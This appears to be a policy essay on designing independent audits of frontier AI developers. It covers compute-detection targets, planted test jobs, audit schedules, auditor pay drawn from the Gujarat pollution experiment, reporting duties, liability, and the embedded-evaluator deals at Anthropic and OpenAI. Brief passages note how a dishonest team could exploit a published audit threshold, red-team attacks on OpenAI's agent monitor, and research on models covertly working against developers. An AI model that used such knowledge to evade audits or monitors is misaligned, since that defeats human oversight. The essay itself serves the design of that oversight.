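> For each month, the auditor must have at least a 90% chance of detecting undeclared work that used 360,000 chip-hours or more, within 30 days of the end of the month. This requirement covers work concealed by any method on the regulator's list. If there was no undeclared work, the chance of a false alarm must be no more than 1%.

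Sampling 451 records would meet the 90% target for false entries if the auditor recognised every false record it picked. To look for missing entries, the auditor would need the chip accounts. It should publish its calculation so that a regulator can see which disguises it considered.

The regulator can test the promise by secretly planting undeclared jobs. If the auditor finds all of 29 independently planted jobs, the regulator can be 95% confident that the auditor detects at least 90% of jobs like those. Finding ten out of ten would be weaker evidence, because an auditor who detects only 80% of such jobs would still have about an 11% chance of finding all ten.

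A dishonest team can use a published threshold to work out how much it can do without being caught. The auditor should therefore keep secret which records it will check, check a few small jobs at random, and add up the gaps over the year. The threshold should set the minimum amount of checking, and the auditor must still follow up a tip about a job of any size.

Other items on the audit list need to be measured differently. For abusive customers, the goal could be to catch 90% of planted abusive accounts within three days while banning no more than one in 100 planted innocent accounts. For model weights, the goal could be to stop every staged theft before the file leaves, since detecting a theft a month later doesn't undo it.

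### How often to repeat the checks

Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend occasional deep reviews of things that change slowly, extra reviews after major events, and continuous automated checks of things that change fast. Each conclusion would state the conditions it depends on and expire when they no longer hold. A reasonable schedule for a large developer would be:

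| What to check | How often |
|---|---|
| Model fingerprints, filters and other settings | Continuously, by software |
| Computing power | Monthly, plus random days |
| Planted customers and insiders | In small batches at random times throughout the year |
| Danger tests and attacks on safeguards | Before a major release, and after any change that adds abilities or weakens safeguards |
| Incidents | After every serious one, with a yearly search for unrecorded ones |
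| Release decisions and the safety team's power | Yearly, and after a disputed release |

The interval between visits must also be shorter than the life of the evidence. Suppose Larkfield's team works for its client for two weeks and the system deletes logs after 30 days. Some evidence exists for 44 days, so one visit on a random day of the year has a 12% chance of falling within that period. Monthly visits would always come in time. Requiring the company to keep its logs for at least a year would probably be cheaper than either option, because even an auditor who visits once a year could then look back at every month.

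Repetition can make up for a weak check. If a monthly check has a 20% chance of noticing an ongoing diversion, 12 checks have a 93% chance, although the auditor would need five months on average to notice it. This works only if the checks fail independently, so inspecting the same incomplete ledger 12 times is no better than inspecting it once.

False alarms accumulate too. An honest company that faces ten checks a month, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, has about a 70% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. An alarm should therefore lead to a closer look before anyone announces a violation.

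Nuclear inspectors have a good way to make occasional visits cover the time between them. At some fuel plants, the operator sends its records to an electronic "mailbox" in nearly real time, and inspectors arrive at random with little notice, so the operator must commit to its records before it knows what they will check. Larkfield could similarly deposit its job ledger with the auditor every night. If the auditor later chose to check a night when the team had been working for its client, Larkfield couldn't rewrite that night's ledger.

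## The auditor's duties, pay and independence

Auditors and overseers often leave their strongest powers unused. TÜV Rheinland, which certified the French implant maker PIP, could have made unannounced inspections and tested the silicone, but never did. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees Anthropic, can demand an outside audit of the company's risk reports. By early September 2026 the Trust hadn't asked for one, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, although Anthropic had invited some reviews itself.

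A surprise visit takes up the auditor's time and annoys the client, while most of the benefit goes to other people. A mandate can require the visit, but the auditor may still do it badly if doing it well would mean losing the client.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to pay auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories with a high potential to pollute must have an outside audit every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the air and wastewater, and sends the results to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The rules were otherwise strict on paper, since the regulator could disqualify an auditor for false reports and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

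Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. They took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly chose about half to follow new rules for two years:

- The plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers had assigned at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover proper measurements. Other plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, often less than the measurements would have cost.
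- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the half of auditors whose readings best matched these back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

To compare the two systems, the researchers also back-checked some of the plants that were still choosing their own auditors:

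| | Plant chose and paid the auditor | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Soot and dust readings that auditors put just under the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Back-checks that fell in that range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

Under the old rules, 59% of back-check readings for soot and dust were over the limit, but auditors reported only 7% of plants as over it. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more honestly at the plants with the new ones, so the reform didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

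About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less than the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for some of the difference, and capping the most extreme readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

Nearly all of the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. This is probably because an honest report was likely to bring severe penalties only for the dirtiest plants. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was less than 50% over.

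Duflo and colleagues tested the reforms as a package, so they couldn't measure the effect of each part separately. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. They also argue that the parts depend on each other. An auditor could take the higher fee and keep inventing numbers if there were no back-checks, and auditors known for leniency would still win clients if they weren't assigned to them.

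The researchers tentatively put the cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300. The experiment lasted only two years, and they warn that the back-checkers might eventually have started colluding with the auditors. They later promoted the findings within Indian government agencies and to the US Environmental Protection Agency, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*.

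### Factory audits, and audits of the auditors

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) studied nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at factories that supply international brands. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory, rather than the buyer, paid for the audit, and when an auditor on the team had visited the factory before. Teams with less experience or training also reported fewer, as did all-male teams.

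The study could count only the violations that auditors reported, because it had no back-checks to show how many there really were. A factory might have fewer violations on the second visit because it fixed some after the first. The result on payment is more convincing, because it agrees with the Gujarat experiment, which did have back-checks.

The PCAOB, which regulates American financial auditors, does something like a back-check. Its inspectors choose completed audits, read the working papers and decide whether the auditors had enough evidence for their opinions. In the 2024 inspections, they found too little evidence in 39% of the audits they reviewed, down from 46% the year before. The rate for the four largest US firms fell from 26% to 20%.

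Inspectors pick many risky audits on purpose, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. An opinion without enough evidence can also be correct. Still, the best firms fell short in a fifth of the audits inspected, despite having detailed standards, long experience and good reason to expect an inspector. A legislator should expect early AI audits to be worse.

### A market with few clients and few auditors

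Gujarat had 42 audit firms for several hundred plants. AI has perhaps half a dozen frontier companies and about as many outside groups with real experience examining them, so some of these reforms would work better in AI than others would.

Central payment should transfer well to AI auditing because it doesn't need a large market. An AI auditor with three equally large clients would lose a third of its income by upsetting one of them. If six developers each paid $5 million a year into an independent fund, the fund could spend $30 million a year on audits and pay auditors the same fee whatever they reported.

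Random assignment is harder when few auditors are qualified. If there are only four and two of them have advised the developer, the lottery is between the other two. But a lottery may not be necessary, since a regulator can stop a developer from shopping for a lenient auditor by making the choice itself. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's books. For an AI developer, a term of three or four years would be reasonable, during which the company could not dismiss the auditor.

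Back-checks work for some items on an AI audit list. A second team can recheck a sample of computing jobs or a model's fingerprint. But two honest experts can disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate. An accuracy bonus should therefore depend only on questions with a known answer, such as how many of the regulator's planted jobs the auditor found. If auditors earned a bonus for agreeing with a second expert on matters of judgement, they would learn to guess that expert's opinion.

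The factory study suggests changing the people who audit regularly. Because there are so few audit organisations, the mandate should require rotation of individuals rather than firms. A team of six could replace two members every six months, so that each person stays for 18 months and the team never loses all of its knowledge at once.

The small market also makes it hard to punish a bad auditor. Duflo and colleagues note that auditors in concentrated markets have more reason to protect their reputations, but that recent American history suggests concern for reputation isn't enough without oversight. If a country has three licensed AI auditors and revokes one licence, two developers might have nobody to audit them. A regulator could more credibly threaten fines or a repeat audit at the auditor's expense.

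### Following up, disclosing limits and correcting opinions

Even an honest, well-paid auditor needs to know what it must do when it finds a problem. A mandate can impose five main duties, each of which has a drawback.

The duty to follow up red flags keeps an auditor from ignoring evidence of wrongdoing, but it can make an audit very expensive. Under a flat fee, which worked well in Gujarat, the auditor bears the extra expense of being diligent. If three people who each cost $2,000 a day spend 30 extra days on a suspicious server, the auditor loses $180,000. The central fund should pay for that extra work separately, after the regulator confirms that the red flag was real.

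Disclosing limits on scope takes the auditor almost no effort and lets readers discount a clean result. But lawyers may make the disclosure so long that nobody reads it, and a detailed list could show a thief which systems the auditor did not check. The auditor should put the few limits that could change its conclusion on the first page, and give the sensitive details only to the regulator.

If financial auditors learn of a fact that existed when they signed a report and would have changed it, they must act to stop people relying on the report. An AI auditor needs a broader duty that also covers later changes, because the company may change the model a week after a sound audit. The auditor can't act on changes it doesn't know about, and a company with a clean report has a reason not to disclose them. The company should therefore have to notify the auditor of certain changes, such as giving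 a model new tools or weakening a filter. Too many small corrections would teach readers to ignore them, so the auditor should issue one only when its conclusion changes.

### Reporting to a regulator

Unlike AI auditors under the Illinois act, financial auditors in the United States have had to report some discoveries to the government since 1995. If an auditor finds a serious illegal act and management won't deal with it, the auditor tells the board, which then has one business day to inform the Securities and Exchange Commission. If the board doesn't, the auditor must do so by the end of the next business day.

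The usual objection to a duty to report is that staff will stop talking to the auditor. Psychotherapy offers some evidence. Many American states require therapists to warn people whom their patients threaten. The economist Griffin Edwards estimated in 2014 that these laws raised homicides by about 5%, possibly because patients confided less or therapists avoided dangerous patients. This is one study in a very different field, but it suggests that a duty to report can keep people from learning what they need to report.

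An AI mandate can limit this damage by making the duty to report narrow. The auditor should have to report concealment, false statements to officials and serious dangers that the company refuses to fix, but not ordinary mistakes that the company is correcting. At the fictional Larkfield, the team with the secret client would not have confided in the auditor anyway, but an engineer who forgot to rerun a safety test might have, and a duty to report every lapse would discourage that.

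American aviation similarly protects pilots who report their own errors. NASA, not the aviation regulator, collects the confidential reports, and the regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it promptly.

### Warning of imminent danger

The mandate should require the auditor to call both the company and the regulator as soon as the auditor has good reason to believe that a danger is real and too urgent to leave for the report. The FRONTIER Act would give licensed assessors 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the government, which is too long if someone is already copying a model's weights.

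An auditor's warning can justify suspending a model even if it will probably prove to be a false alarm. Suppose that a two-day suspension would cost the company $100 million and prevent a $50 billion disaster if the danger is real. Suspension is then worthwhile if the chance of disaster is above 0.2%. But an auditor that raised the alarm at 1% would be wrong about 99 times in 100, and officials would soon ignore its warnings. The auditor should give its probability estimate with every warning, and the regulator should decide whether to suspend the model.

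A public warning could also reveal a weakness to attackers before anyone has fixed it. The auditor should therefore warn officials first, and the public once disclosure no longer makes the attack easier. The law should protect an auditor that gives a warning in good faith and turns out to be wrong. Otherwise urgent warnings will be delayed while the auditor's lawyers discuss the risk of a defamation suit.

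### Liability or immunity

Letting victims sue when a catastrophe follows a careless audit would give auditors a reason to be careful and insurers a reason to ask about auditors' methods. But audit firms that couldn't afford the damages might qualify their reports so heavily that nobody could rely on them.

The FRONTIER Act would give its licensed assessors of adequacy almost complete immunity. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in a follow-up to his September essay on slowing AI development that compliance with AI legislation shouldn't protect a company from liability, and that courts should apportion responsibility by fault (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). He was writing about developers, but the same principle is a good argument against blanket immunity for auditors.

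An AI auditor could owe damages of up to ten times its fee for negligence, with no cap for recklessness or deliberate deception. German law offers a model for such a cap. After Wirecard collapsed, Germany raised the cap on what auditors of listed companies owe their clients for negligence from €4 million to €16 million, and removed the cap for gross negligence.

Even without immunity, liability is a weak incentive when disasters are rare. Suppose an auditor can save $1 million by skipping some checks, with a 1% chance that this leads to a catastrophe and a successful lawsuit. If liability is capped at $50 million, the expected cost is at most $500,000, so skipping the checks is profitable. If there is instead a 20% chance that an inspector notices and the fine is $10 million, the expected cost is $2 million, which is more than the auditor saves. Regular back-checks with moderate fines would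 therefore probably do more to keep auditors careful than the threat of a large lawsuit.

### Who should do the work

| Type of auditor | Main advantages | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Private firm | Can hire quickly, insure itself and serve several developers | Wants repeat business, and may sell the developer other services |
| Nonprofit | No shareholders, and donors can cover its costs | Depends on donors, and on companies for voluntary access |
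| Government body | Legal powers, security clearances and public funding | Slower hiring, lower pay and political pressure |

A private auditor's other business can compromise its independence even if a neutral fund pays for the audit. Anthropic chose Faculty, part of the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, an outsider who works within the company. Since December 2025, Accenture has also partnered with Anthropic to help businesses adopt Claude models. A good conflict-of-interest rule would cover the auditor's whole corporate group, not only the audit team.

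Nonprofits have become a serious alternative. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, according to its *Updates* (2026). That is enough to pay for several deep audits. METR also disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models. It believes nobody obtained sensitive information, but developers can fairly ask whether a small organisation can protect their secrets.

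A nonprofit can also depend on a company without taking its money. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public*, METR and Redwood Research edited the structure, emphasis and tone of their report on the Hugging Face attack after feedback from OpenAI. They said they removed nothing else important to their conclusions, but admitted that fear of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents had influenced what they wrote and redacted. A legal right of access would have reduced that fear by making reviewers less dependent on invitations.

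Organisations with other work have more freedom than evaluators that can do nothing without a company's permission. Buck Shlegeris says that losing official relationships with developers would be a nuisance for Redwood but not a threat to its existence.

A regulator should choose the auditor and run the back-checks, while firms and nonprofits do most of the audits. The government could do the audits that require security clearances. This gives officials a lot of influence, so they should have to publish their reasons for choosing each auditor, and developers should be able to challenge an auditor with a genuine conflict of interest.

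Anthropic has proposed similar rules, which would require developers to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The rules would also create a system to rate and assign evaluators, so that companies can't choose the most lenient one. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* adds that governments and industry should set standards for evaluators and make sure they have funding.

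### Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026 Amodei proposed that every frontier developer let independent evaluators work inside the company permanently, and Anthropic committed to doing so immediately. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the evaluators would have the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams and could publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control. In a post quoted in The Tribune's *Must slow the pace down* (2026), Amodei said the evaluators would check adherence to safety measures, report on incidents and assess models during training.

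The evaluators would have desks, badges and company computers. Anthropic could redact sensitive information, but it could not redact a finding just because it was unfavourable. Amodei compared the evaluators to bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026).

Bank supervisors can lose their independence even though they work for the government and can stay whether or not the bank approves. A 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York by the finance professor David Beim found that the New York Fed's supervisors had become too deferential to the banks they oversaw.

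Critics of Amodei's proposal expect the same. The mathematician Maurice Chiodo told Krywko that auditors who go to staff drinks on Fridays will find it hard to criticise people who have almost become their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo also thinks a company whose first proposal includes a right to redact has already failed on safety, and Edwards expects decisions about redactions to be political and commercial.

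They are right about the danger, but outsiders who visit for only two days may not see enough of the evidence. METR and Redwood planned a two-day first visit to OpenAI, which grew to six days over three visits, and they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last one. Auditors should therefore have permanent access, with regular changes in the people who use it.

### What the companies have agreed to since

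OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon made a similar pledge. More than 200 researchers then signed a public letter listing the evaluators' minimum conditions, including independent control of findings and protection from retaliation. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

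The companies also worried that evaluators would carry secrets to competitors. One measure under discussion was to have employees watch the evaluators work, which would discourage staff from speaking freely. Another would bar an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That rule would protect secrets but quickly use up the few qualified people. Six developers with six evaluators each would need 36 people, none of whom could compare two companies directly.

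Later in October, Anthropic gave METR much of what Amodei had promised. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of access, with METR in the highest. Evaluators may not hold shares in the developer or take funding from it, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*.

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall well short of Altman's promise. The clearest published terms at the two companies are:

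| Evaluator | Work and access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, with access much like the risk teams'; no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | No company veto; narrow redactions that METR can question publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Reviews the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
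| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, studying whether models covertly work against their developers | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, studying the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | No public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers misbehaviour in one large training run. The fourth evaluator, Goodfire, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers understand and fix their models, which is useful but closer to consulting than to auditing. As Mowshowitz points out, none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, so the arrangement lacks even a basic compliance audit.

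Apollo's terms also show how a company can control evidence without a veto. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Apollo can't publish what they say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. That is better than silence, but an employee's concern could still go unpublished.

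Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired, and who were closely involved with the Hugging Face investigation, said the structure made it easy for the company to hide things. OpenAI reportedly fired them for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. Whether or not the firings were justified, they will probably make the researchers' former colleagues more careful about what they tell Apollo.

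Anthropic's terms are stronger than OpenAI's. But both companies chose their evaluators, and no law prevents either from changing its terms next year.

### Trusting a conclusion drawn from secret evidence

Even an evaluator with complete freedom will sometimes have to leave its best evidence out of a report, and readers will then have to decide how much of the report to believe without seeing that evidence.

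Readers can trust an audit more easily if the auditor publishes facts instead of only a verdict. Shlegeris points out that readers can accept a plain fact as long as they believe the auditor isn't lying. For example, METR reported in October 2026 that one of its staff and one of Redwood's had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and had found several new weaknesses. Readers can't check this, but they can understand it without trusting anyone's judgement about what counts as safe.

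The auditor should also state what kind of evidence supports each conclusion. In its review of Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report, METR tries to mark where its conclusions depend on private evidence. A mandate could require a label on every important conclusion, such as "we tested this", "we read the original records" or "the company told us". A reader would treat a claim that a model is far below a danger threshold very differently if it were labelled "the company told us" rather than "we tested this".

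When the auditor can't reveal a fact, it can describe what is missing. After METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, Lucas Sato of METR listed the redactions, which included some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and said that none had affected the conclusions. In its report on four companies' internal agents, METR similarly said that no further redactions were important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. Such statements are valuable, but they come from the people whose judgement the reader is trying to check.

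To check that judgement, the regulator could give the unredacted report to a second auditor that neither the company nor the first auditor chose, and ask whether the evidence supports the conclusions. The second auditor would publish only its answer and any disagreement. Reading a report takes much less time than repeating an audit, so a regulator could do this every year.

The mandate could also limit how long the full report stays secret. The auditor would deposit the report with the regulator and publish a digital fingerprint of it, which would reveal any later alteration. After two or three years, the regulator would release everything in it that was no longer dangerous or commercially valuable. Auditors would know that readers would eventually compare their conclusions with the evidence, but the release would come too late to help anyone deciding now whether to use the model.

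A clean report is worth less if the auditor isn't independent, even if the auditor is very competent. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a developer has a serious hidden problem, and the auditor would find one 70% of the time. If the auditor always reports what it finds and never raises a false alarm, a clean report lowers the reader's estimate to about 7%. If the auditor would suppress a third of its bad findings to keep its access, a clean report lowers the estimate only to about 12%.

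An auditor that depends on a company's goodwill has little reason to invent a problem, so readers can usually give more weight to its criticism than to its praise.
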